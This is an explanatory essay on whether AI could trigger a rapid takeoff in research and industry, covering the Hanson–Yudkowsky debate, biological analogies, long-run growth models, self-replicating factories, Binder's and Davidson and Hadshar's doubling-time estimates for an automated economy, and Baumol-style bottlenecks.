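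AI may also speed up its own development for a while and then run out of easy gains. Some of the best results so far are in making existing programs run faster, where success is easy to check. But a program that already gets half the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Yudkowsky's compiler stopped improving for much the same reason.

### Shared gains and narrow gains

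Hanson argued that leaks of information hold back a leader, but leaks may speed up the field as a whole. Burtsev shows that several laboratories can together cross the threshold even if none would cross it alone. Suppose each gain at one of two laboratories leads to a later gain 0.7 times as large there and 0.4 times as large at the other. Neither would keep accelerating on its own, because 0.7 is less than 1, but across the two laboratories each gain leads to later gains totaling 1.1 times its size.

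| Round | Gain at first laboratory | Gain at second laboratory | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 0.09 |

The total grows by 10 percent each round while the first laboratory's lead almost disappears. Hanson could therefore be right that no small team would pull far ahead, and Yudkowsky could still be right that AI would improve explosively. If the laboratories in this example stopped all leaks, each gain would instead shrink by 30 percent a round.

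Accelerating AI research would not necessarily make the economy grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. An AI can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, so it can practise such tasks repeatedly without human help. Finding out whether a factory layout or a new material works takes much longer. AI could therefore improve quickly at software and mathematics while the rest of the economy changed slowly.

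Progress on a narrow task could still spread to other work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI built only to improve test scores might discover how to learn from very few examples. The same method could help AI learn practical work for which little data exists, including factory work.

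## The argument from biology: replicators and human brains

Engineers have not yet built a machine that copies itself from raw materials, or one that keeps improving its own design without help. Biology offers examples of something close to both, and Yudkowsky used two in his 2008 debate with Hanson. One is the first molecule that copied itself, from which all later life descends. The other is the human brain, which resembles a chimpanzee's in its basic plan but gave humans control of the planet.

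| | First replicator | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| In place of the invention | A molecule that copied itself, with occasional errors | A fairly small set of changes to an ape's brain |
| In place of the industry | All later life | The human population and everything it makes |
| The clock | Life at least 3.5 billion years ago; animals about 600 million years ago | Split from chimpanzees 6 to 7 million years ago; farming about 10,000; industry about 250 |

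### The first molecule that copied itself

In "The First World Takeover", a post in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky wrote that for about nine billion years after the Big Bang, nothing in the universe built on earlier success. A star that burned for an unusually long time did not make the next star burn longer. His argument has four steps:

1. Before the first replicator, complex things could arise only by accident.
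2. The replicator made copies, some with errors. A few of these copied themselves better than the original, and their own errors led to further improvements.
3. Nothing else was improving in this way, so the descendants of one molecule took over.
4. A machine that improves itself would be a comparable change, so earlier trends are a poor guide to what would follow.

Yudkowsky thought copying errors mattered far more than the number of copies. If a few dozen modern cells replaced several tons of early replicators, life would weigh almost nothing, but it would be billions of years further along in its evolution, and a handful of doublings would restore the lost weight.

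This makes the replicator a better precedent for self-improving AI than for a self-replicating factory. A factory that makes exact copies of itself could multiply, as flies and rats do, but the copies would not improve unless engineers kept changing the design.

The replicator is also a poor precedent for speed, since about three billion years passed between the first life and the first animals. Yudkowsky could reply that an intelligent machine would find improvements much faster than chance errors do. That may be true, but then the expected speed comes from an assumption about the machine rather than from the history of life. The replicator's complete victory is an equally poor precedent, because it had no competitors that could copy or resist it, whereas a new machine would face rival companies and governments.

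### Chimpanzees and humans

In another post, "Surprised by Brains", Yudkowsky imagined a believer and a sceptic who have watched the whole history of life and are now looking at the first humans. The believer predicts that these creatures will one day design complex machines in a matter of centuries. The sceptic objects that chimpanzees share 95 percent of their genome with humans, so they should be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. The believer answers that whatever a chimpanzee could give in return for an idea would not be worth the effort of explaining it.

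The argument behind the dialogue runs as follows:

1. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently by evolutionary standards, and their brains have much the same plan.
2. Humans can nevertheless do things that chimpanzees cannot do at all. Chimpanzees have not built slower ships or less efficient power stations.
3. Some fairly small changes to a mind must therefore produce very large gains in ability.
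4. AI developers might find such a change, and they could put it into use much faster than evolution did.

The third step is the most secure, because one example is enough to prove that such changes exist, though not to show how common they are or how likely developers are to find one.

The dates also complicate the argument from biology. Fossil skulls show that our ancestors' brains grew from about 450 cubic centimetres three million years ago to about 1,350 today. Our species appears in the fossil record roughly 300,000 years ago and lived entirely by foraging until about 10,000 years ago. A brain capable of running an industrial economy therefore existed for about 97 percent of our species' history before anyone farmed. It lacked complementary investment, in the sense used for steam and electricity.

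Hanson accepted most of this history but drew a different conclusion from it. Chimpanzees could not acquire the human improvements because species cannot exchange genes, so the improvements spread only as humans spread. People can imitate one another, so Hanson thought the important question was what would stop rivals from copying the next great innovation. He saw a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 percent.

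### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Hanson preferred to treat human brains, farming and industry as the starts of successive growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted this idea to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. In the simple version of his model, total output is the sum of several economies, each growing at its own constant rate. A small, fast-growing economy makes little difference until it overtakes the older one, and then world growth speeds up.

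The version he preferred also lets the data determine how abrupt each changeover was. If *x* is the output of the old economy and *y* that of the new one, then

total output = (*x*<sup>*a*</sup> + *y*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>1/*a*</sup>

When *a* is 1, this is the simple sum. A large *a* makes the changeover sharp, and an *a* close to zero makes it gradual. Hanson's best fit gave an *a* of 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He suggested that farming replaced foraging quickly because they needed the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other.

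| Growth mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains (size, not output) | 34 million years | 34 million years |
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed mode, from about 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In the preferred version, each growth mode is between about 140 and 240 times as fast as the one before. If the next mode were faster by a similar factor, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's illustration, a new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

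That forecast depends heavily on the choice of model. The simple sum has a slower, unnamed mode between farming and industry, so the past speed-ups are less regular, and the next doubling time could be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. In each version, one of the speed-ups is calculated by comparing economic output with the size of animal brains, a different kind of quantity. Without that speed-up, the preferred version has two examples to extrapolate from.

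The timing is even less certain. If the next mode began after output had grown as much as it did during an earlier one, the simple sum would put its start in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which earlier mode is used. The preferred version gives 1976, 1996 or 2072. Three of these seven dates have passed without a new mode. In the 2008 debate, Hanson put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

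Hanson tested the models by fitting them to data from before 1900 and predicting how much output would grow over the following century. The simple sum predicted growth by a factor of 35, close to the actual 37, while the version he preferred predicted only 22. His preferred version has overestimated growth since then. It implies that world output should have doubled about every 13 years after 2000, as the economy approached the industrial mode's full growth rate. Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that the doubling that began in 2000 took until 2019.

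### One accelerating curve, or several jumps

Roodman fits the same long history with a single curve on which growth keeps accelerating. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, his model is

growth rate = *s* × *y*<sup>*B*</sup>

Here *y* is world output and *s* is a constant. Economists have a plausible reason to expect *B* to be above zero: a larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can use the same invention at once. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, and the next doubling takes about 68 percent as long.

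The doubling times then shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. After the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019, the next would take 13 years, the one after it 9, and all the rest would be over by about 2060. Roodman's full model predicts faster growth at today's level of output, so it puts the explosion earlier, in 2047. He does not think output can become infinite. He suggests that growth may rise greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or that the economy may collapse. In either case, he suggests, the world is less stable than the last two centuries make it look.

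This kind of curve has misled people before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Growth has instead slowed to about 1 percent a year.

The claim that one invention can cause a takeoff depends heavily on which of the two models is right. In Hanson's model, a new way of producing things starts small and then sets a new growth rate for the whole economy. In Roodman's, the farming and industrial revolutions are small deviations from one long growth curve, so growth would have accelerated at about the same time whichever inventions had come first.

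The ancient data can hardly distinguish between them. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, doubts that estimates of the distant past are reliable enough to show whether growth accelerated smoothly. Nobody recorded output in the ancient world, so the economist Brad De Long, whose series Hanson adapted, inferred it from population estimates. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson used just two population figures. Genetic evidence suggested about 10,000 people two million years ago, and a separate estimate from 1984 gave half a million some 750,000 years ago. Those two figures alone imply a doubling about every 220,000 years, almost exactly the speed of his foraging mode.

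A commenter on Garfinkel's essay, who had built a statistical model of the same history, conceded that the data might be too poor for advanced mathematics to help. The commenter added that any curve, even the Manhattan skyline, fits the data if one treats whatever it misses as random error.

The archaeological record has similar problems. *Testing My Growth Model*, a blog post by Hanson, quotes a report of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. According to the report, many archaeologists now attribute apparent revolutions to gaps in the record or to changing conditions.

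Farming doesn't look much like a single invention either. People in the Near East, China, New Guinea and the Americas began growing crops independently, within a few thousand years of one another. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* attributes the change mainly to the climate, which warmed after the last ice age and, after an abrupt cold spell, stayed warm. If so, the change in climate made farming worthwhile for many groups that already knew a lot about plants.

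### What natural selection rewarded

Christiano answered the comparison with chimpanzees in a 2018 essay, which Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection had hardly ever favoured technological ability in them. Suppose a chimpanzee finds a better way to crack nuts and all fifty members of its group copy it. Everyone eats better, but the inventor leaves no more offspring than its neighbours, so the genes that helped it invent the method do not become more common. Under these conditions, simple changes that would make an ape much better at science could go unused for millions of years. Once conditions changed, technological ability could rise very quickly.

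AI developers, by contrast, test their systems for usefulness and keep the changes that increase it. Christiano therefore expected usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, even if abilities that nobody was measuring improved suddenly. In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Rohin Shah compared this to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra for a research project. The physicist gets better at algebra suddenly, because years of physics have made it easy to learn, but progress in physics has been steady.

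Ngo's best reply is that culture may become valuable abruptly, whatever natural selection rewards. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, then

average number of generations the skill lasts = 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

A skill lasts ten generations on average when *p* is 90 percent, twenty when it is 95 percent, and a hundred when it is 99 percent. The value of a species' culture would therefore rise faster and faster as the species gradually became better at imitation. A commenter objected that some skills, such as catching a fish, are much easier to copy than others, such as building a house. Different skills would start to last at different times, so the total number could still grow smoothly. Ngo agreed this was a good point, but thought accurate copying would matter more where one skill depended on another.

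Ngo also doubted that developers would always notice simple improvements. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, most AI researchers dismissed neural networks, which later proved the most successful approach. He gave only a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to AI. If they miss one for years while computers keep improving, discovering it could have a large effect at once. Even so, he wrote that these arguments had moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

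Christiano's reply greatly weakens the chimpanzee comparison because it explains the jump from chimpanzees to humans without assuming anything unusual about intelligence. It doesn't show that deliberate engineering always progresses smoothly, and nuclear weapons are a clear exception.

### How much of the work culture did

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance less to individual intelligence than to knowledge accumulated over many generations. In 1861, for example, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior. They ate nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people knew how to prepare safely, but they did not prepare it properly, and they grew weaker and died. Their companion at the creek, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha people took him in.

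Experiments support this. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a long series of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but were much better at learning from others, so their main advantage at that age was an ability to acquire culture.

If culture caused most of the human takeoff, the takeoff is weaker evidence that a better brain design leads directly to power. Quintin Pope makes this argument in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. Each animal starts learning almost from scratch, and nearly everything it learns is lost when it dies because only its genes pass to the next generation. Progress sped up enormously when humans began to pass on much of what they had learned. AI developers do not discard everything a system has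 learned before making a small change to its design, so Pope expects no comparable jump from preserving what was learned.

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, warns against explaining the human takeoff by listing how modern humans differ from chimpanzees. Chihuahuas are far more docile than wolves, but that doesn't show that their ancestors succeeded because they had an unused capacity for docility. Likewise, the ability to absorb culture could be partly a result of the takeoff rather than its cause.

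Culture also required a brain that could use it. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, with access to language, tools and patient teachers, have learned only a small part of what a child learns. Henrich describes a start-up problem in which large brains are an advantage only if there is plenty to learn from others, but nobody can build up that much knowledge without large brains. He thinks several circumstances helped our ancestors overcome this problem, including life on the ground, which freed their hands and made it easier to find tools that others had left behind. Brains and culture each made the other more valuable, so neither was the single invention.

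### What carries over to machines

An engineered technology could share the most important feature of the human case, that each gain can build on earlier ones. It could also spread gains faster and more accurately, since people pass on skills slowly and with mistakes, while a company can copy a computer program exactly in seconds. Today's AI models have already learned from a large part of human writing, so they can't repeat the leap from having no culture to having one. But models mostly stop learning when training ends, and what one copy works out on a job does not automatically reach the others. If developers found a reliable way to combine the experience of millions of copies, AI could make a smaller version of the leap that Pope describes.

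The analogy to human brains is weaker when it comes to copying. Chimpanzees could not copy the human brain, but engineers can buy, steal or study a rival's machine, though secrecy may slow them down.

Partial success is also worth more in engineering than in nature. Ngo notes that an animal must do everything it needs to survive, whereas people can do the parts of a job that an AI cannot. The first animals with half of a language may have gained very little from it, but an AI that handles half of an accountant's work can already earn money and attract investment. It should therefore start to affect the economy before it can do the whole job.

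The timescale is the part of the biological analogy that applies least to industry. Evolution was slow because animals had to grow up and breed, and because no designer could change a hundred things at once. Engineers do not face those delays, though they still need time to build and test each new machine.

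## Calculations for machines that build more machines

A self-replicating production system is a set of machines that can make every part of another such set. It is the strongest candidate for a single invention that triggers an industrial takeoff, because if robots could build more robots, the number of human workers would no longer limit production. Binder notes that Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that most investment only replaces worn-out capital. Extra factories would currently have nobody to run them, but robot workers would make it profitable to invest far more.

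### From von Neumann to Drexler

In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann gave a lecture on how a machine could build a copy of itself. His machine uses a description of itself twice. It first follows the description as instructions for building a new machine, then copies the description mechanically and puts the copy inside the new machine. Because of the copying step, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways. But von Neumann let his machine pick finished parts from a store, so he showed only that self-replication is logically possible.

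In the summer of 1980 a NASA study group designed a factory that would mine the Moon's soil, refine it and shape it into parts. NASA never built the factory, but the group estimated that a 100-tonne "seed" version could build a copy of itself in about a year, apart from a few items that were hard to make on the Moon, such as microchips.

Needing even a small share of imported parts can limit a factory's growth. Suppose a 100-tonne lunar factory doubles every year, and 5 percent of the mass of each addition has to come from Earth. The first copy needs 5 tonnes of imports. After ten doublings the factory weighs 102,400 tonnes, and the next doubling needs 5,120 tonnes of imports. From then on, the factory can grow only as fast as people on Earth can make and launch the missing parts.

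Drexler's assembler would avoid the problem by building everything from atoms. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he imagined one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. In ten hours, one assembler could double 36 times and become 2<sup>36</sup>, or about 69 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has built an assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that mechanical fingers would be too thick and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that the molecular machinery in cells already assembles complicated molecules without them.

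### Whether a small group could do without suppliers

On 27 November 2008, during their debate about AI, Yudkowsky and Hanson each published a post on self-sufficient manufacturing. In "Total Nano Domination", collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky asked why no company or country had used computers to outgrow everyone else. He answered that a firm with better software still buys its chips and electricity from others, and its own discoveries do not make those better or cheaper. A factory that worked with atoms could make its own parts and solar cells, so an improvement could speed up its whole supply chain. He cited a calculation by Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, that some tiny replicators could spread across the Earth in two days, and suggested that a one-week lead with such machines might be enough to take over the world.

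Yudkowsky then gave several reasons to doubt this. A group with replicators would still have to design and debug weapons or other ways of using its power. Self-replication also comes in degrees, since a machine may make 50, 90 or 99 percent of its own parts. By the time one country reached 100 percent, its rivals would probably be close behind, and they would still have nuclear missiles. He was willing to believe in a gradual path that gave nobody a sudden advantage, but he thought the resulting world would be less stable, because a country could put a laboratory result into all its weapons within minutes.

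Hanson's "Dreams of Autarky", extracted from an essay he wrote in 1999, argued that people who write about the future underestimate how much everyone depends on trade. A self-sufficient colony would be easier to found under the sea or in Antarctica than in space, yet hardly anyone wants to found one in either place. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade stay far ahead of them. Drexler's factory would also have to control quality, handle waste and recover from errors with no people present, which would take much better AI than existed at the time.

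In the comments, both men expected factories to become more automated gradually. Hanson pointed out that automated factories could still specialise and send one another parts. Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary computer does most of its own calculations, although it could cheaply send them to distant specialised machines. In a later post, "Whither Manufacturing?", Hanson denied any general trend towards local production. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output grows roughly with its volume, while its cost grows with its surface area. Doubling the output therefore multiplies the cost by only 2<sup>2/3</sup>, or about 1.59, which makes each tonne about 21 percent cheaper. A small group that made everything for itself would lose such savings.

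Hanson made the stronger case about small groups, and Yudkowsky conceded much of the point. But Hanson's argument does not rule out a takeoff of the whole economy. If robots could do every job, existing industries could keep trading with one another and all grow together. The two main estimates of how fast this could happen are for an entire industrial economy, so they do not require anyone to replace the world's division of labour.

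### Dividing capital by output

The simpler of the two estimates comes from *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They call it a rough research note. They expect an industrial explosion to have three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots take over all physical work, and finally very small machines build things from the atoms up.

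They think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold, because AI would make workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and the number of manual workers would double as people left office jobs. The figure for firms comes from comparing the best firms with the average and is probably too high. In a more detailed series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder reports that a factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average one. Only about a third of the differences in productivity between factories come from things AI could plausibly improve, such as management.

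For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar ask how long factories take to produce their own value:

doubling time ≈ value of capital ÷ value added per year

In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so the answer is about two years. (The note prints both figures in billions. They must be trillions, because *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses data from the same source, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, and has about $27 trillion of plant and equipment in the whole private economy. The ratio is the same either way.)

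Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate in both directions. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and about half the cost of making new capital is human labour, which the formula leaves out. But automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They settle on roughly a year or less.

The formula leaves out compound growth. New capital starts producing before the two years are over, so with constant reinvestment the stock grows by 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or 48 percent, a year and doubles in ln(2) ÷ 0.48, or 1.4, years. If 8 percent of the stock wears out each year, the doubling time rises to 1.7 years. A bigger problem is that manufacturers buy ore, electricity and transport from other industries, which would need more capital too.

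In their second method, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would earn $240,000 a year, so it would repay a price of $100,000 in five months. But that price covers only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads the cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of factories has to double every year, buyers must cover the cost about ten times as fast, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human office work brings it back to about one year.

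They give this method less weight, and their estimates of the first doubling time are not quite consistent. The main text gives a time on the order of a year, while the appendix concludes with a few years. Either would be extremely fast for a whole economy.

### The fastest growth of two industries

Von Neumann had already shown how to find the fastest rate at which an economy of industries that supply one another can grow if it reinvests everything. His paper appeared in German in 1937 and in English in 1945.

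Suppose an economy has 100 identical machines and two industries. A machine in a steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a workshop can build four new machines a year, each from 10 tonnes of steel. The number of new machines depends on how the economy divides its existing machines between the two industries.

| Machines making steel | Machines building machines | Steel is enough for | Workshops can build | New machines a year |
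|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 40 | 40 |

The best division is 80 to 20, because neither industry then holds the other back. If a tenth of all machines wear out each year, the stock grows by 70 percent a year. The general rule for the fastest growth rate, *g*, is that for every product

output = amount used up as material + amount replacing worn-out capital + *g* × amount in use as capital

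For machines, this gives 80 = 0 + 10 + *g* × 100, so *g* is 0.7 and the economy doubles in ln(2) ÷ 0.7, or about one year. For steel, all 800 tonnes go into new machines.

If each machine needs an operator and only 100 people are available, the economy cannot usefully grow. If a robot can be the operator and takes a tenth as much steel and workshop time to build as a machine, the economy makes 73 machines with robots each year instead of 80 without them, and doubles in 1.1 years. Robots that can do the job therefore allow fast growth even if they take a moderate amount of steel and workshop time to build.

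### Binder's calculation for American industry

Binder applied this method to 402 American industries. (The underlying posts use 398, plus one industry for robots and one for computing.) The data come from input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, with an error of a couple of percent. The latest detailed tables are from 2017. Binder added government figures on how much equipment each industry owns and how quickly that equipment wears out.

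He assumes the workers are robots whose bodies cost $30,000 each and run all year, which makes each one worth about four human workers. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds other costs one at a time. The table gives the resulting growth rates as doubling times in years.

| Costs included so far | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and equipment only | 1.1 | 0.8 |
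| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Poorer ores and dearer energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Time for construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Consumption by people | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The headline figure of one year therefore applies to an economy that reinvests everything. The last row uses a standard economic model of how much people would choose to save. Binder thinks competition between firms and countries would push saving higher, which is plausible in an arms race but hard to predict otherwise.

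The price of robots matters much less. If robot bodies and computing both cost ten times as much, an economy that reinvests everything and keeps today's hours doubles in 2.1 years instead of 1.2. Construction delays also matter less than one might expect, because builders spread their spending over the project. A factory that takes a year to build ties up the average dollar for about six months. Binder found similar growth rates for most of the 18 developed countries he checked, so the result is not peculiar to American industry.

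Using the methods of 2017 probably makes the estimate of growth too low. Automated factories would not need offices, canteens or driver's cabs. They could also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment when output doubles every year. Even older methods might speed up growth. Binder finds that the economy of 1947 could have doubled more than twice as fast as today's if labour had been free. Manufacturers have since replaced workers with expensive machinery, but robots would make labour cheap again. When he lets industries choose among methods from 1947 to 2017 and makes several other changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. He describes these changes as a grab bag, each with its own uncertainties.

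The averages in the tables could also make growth look too easy. One reader objected that advanced computer chips come from a few very complicated factories whose equipment takes a long time to make, so extra money might not double their output every year. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital the economy would need, but he had not studied them in detail and accepted that grouping them into a larger category might hide the problem. Leontief's success with steel offers only limited support here, because he was projecting a familiar economy five years ahead, while Binder's fastest-growing economy devotes 17 percent of output to machinery, compared with 1 percent today.

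### The first doubling takes longer

Today's economy resembles the last row of the two-industry table. It has plenty of housing, shops and restaurants but few factories that make machine tools, and it would have to build more of these factories before it could grow at full speed. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest way to make this change without reducing anyone's consumption. He tracks the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital.

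If factories keep today's hours, utilities double their output after 4.3 years and double it again 1.9 years later. Running everything round the clock cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, but construction delays and a plausible rate of saving raise it to four or five years. In the early years, prices of physical goods would rise because investors would compete with everyone else for machinery and builders. Binder thinks factories might hire more people for a time.

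Like Binder's other estimates, these times are counted from the point when AI and robots can already do all the work. They also leave out any delay before investors believe that AI and robots can do this.

Binder also considers a separate automated sector whose investors reinvest everything it makes. If they put 13 percent of national income into it each year, roughly what Americans now invest in buildings and equipment, total output would double in about five years. If they invested only 0.1 percent, it would take about twelve. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only seven years because the automated sector itself doubles about once a year, and seven doublings multiply its output by 128. A modest project could therefore eventually transform the economy, but it would be buying parts and materials from everyone else in the meantime, and rivals would have twelve years to notice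 and start their own.

### Materials and energy

Minerals seem unlikely to stop the first few doublings. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost have a small effect on growth. Copper is one of the scarcer metals. Miners now work ores with about 0.5 percent copper. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would need ores with about 0.15 percent, which would make mining roughly three times as capital-intensive. Manufacturers could use aluminium for most wiring instead, though cables and motors would be somewhat bulkier.

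Energy is a tighter limit. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate. Binder's doubling time for round-the-clock factories would rise from 0.9 years to 1.5 with solar power and batteries, or to 1.4 with nuclear power. The solar figure is optimistic because it includes only four hours of storage, and Binder agreed with a reader that a reliable supply would need more.

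### How fast machines could eventually copy themselves

Both estimates are for early growth with existing technology. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them, and they guess that the number of robots would have to double one to five times for the growth rate to double. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three then take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and so on. After 18 doublings, which take just under six years in total, there are about 262,000 times as many robots, and the next doubling takes less than six days.

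No manufacturer's record can support such a long extrapolation. Davidson and Hadshar's formula, with their most favourable assumption, gives a doubling time of less than a second by the time robots use 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. They therefore turn to animals to judge what is physically possible. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds duckweed, a floating plant that can double in under two days, and a bacterium that takes less than ten minutes. It also warns that industry, unlike fruit flies, can be delayed by the need for planning approval.

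The comparison with animals is also generous because flies and rats eat sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, whereas an industrial economy has to start from rock, air and sunlight. Algae come closer, since they grow from light, water and simple chemicals, and the fastest double in a couple of hours. But Binder points out that algae cannot generate electricity or build large, stable structures. Living things show that matter can copy itself quickly, but they don't show that machines able to make steel, engines and computer chips could do the same.

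In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder looks for a limit in physics instead. A power system can't supply the energy for a copy of itself until it has produced as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce that much. Solar panels at large power stations now take about a year, partly because their makers design them to survive outdoors for decades.

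Binder sketches a system of very thin solar panels that last only one year. He finds that it could double in between ten days and a month, counting the power lines, the factories that make everything and transport delays. This roughly matches the range from flies to rats, though he used a quite different method. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out after a few doublings of world power unless engineers found other sources or substitutes. The estimate also applies only to the energy supply, and Binder accepts that robots and chips, with their longer supply chains, could be slower to copy.

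### Robots in 2026

All these calculations assume robots that can do any physical job, which do not exist. In August 2026, Binder cited machines that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and AI models that control robot arms, drones and robot dogs. He also wrote that current AI was not close to doing all human cognitive work, the step he thinks would make capable robots possible.

He argues that the missing part is control rather than hardware. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material, build structures under water and perform surgery. This is good evidence that machines can do some skilled physical work when a person guides them, but weaker evidence about the thousands of other jobs in a factory or mine, because operators have used remote control mainly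 where people could not go and even a slow machine was useful.

Robots are also multiplying much more slowly than in the calculations. Davidson and Hadshar report that the latest doubling of the world's robots took six years, or about 12 percent growth a year. They estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. In Binder's model for round-the-clock factories, the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation begins. Growing from 100,000 to 20 million in that time would require doubling about every six months. Binder compares his figure with a forecast by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that factories could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

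Slow growth so far does not refute the calculations, because today's robots cannot replace most workers and few firms have a reason to buy millions of them. Price is already less of an obstacle than ability. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, less than half the price Binder assumes for a full-sized one.

Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is a podcast interview with Binder. Someone who reposted it on an online forum commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was. This fairly describes both estimates. They strongly support the claim that an economy with fully capable robots could double within a few years, but they contain no evidence about when engineers will build such robots.

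Machines could take much longer to become capable of physical work than of office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which computers can do the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work only after 92. This gap follows from assuming that physical work needs ten million times as much computing as cognitive work and that the supply of computing grows by about 22 percent a year. If the supply grew 3.3-fold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues report for AI chips, the gap would be 13.5 years, though chip production may not keep growing that fast for that long.

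## Growth models in which the slowest task limits output

Estimates of how fast machines could build more machines assume that AI and robots can do every job. If people still have to do a few jobs, those jobs may limit total output. Davidson (2021) illustrates this with cheese sandwiches in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Suppose thirty people make 100 sandwiches an hour, with ten making bread, ten making cheese and ten assembling the sandwiches. If machines then supply unlimited bread and cheese, the ten assemblers still finish only 100 sandwiches an hour.

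Output could rise if the twenty people who used to make bread and cheese learned to assemble sandwiches. With thirty assemblers, the kitchen would make 300 sandwiches an hour. Davidson adds that slow assembly would not matter if customers were happy to eat bread and cheese separately.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described what happens when some industries improve much faster than others. Performing a string quartet takes as many musicians, playing for as long, as it did two centuries ago. But the musicians' pay has to keep up with wages in industries where each worker now produces far more, or they would take other jobs. Concerts therefore become expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep buying what the slowly improving industries produce, those industries take a growing share of spending, and growth in the whole economy falls towards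 their rate. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

Davidson points out that agriculture was once a very large part of the economy, so better farming raised total output a great deal. Farms then improved so much that people in rich countries have plenty of food and spend little of their income on it, so doubling farm productivity again would now add little to total output.

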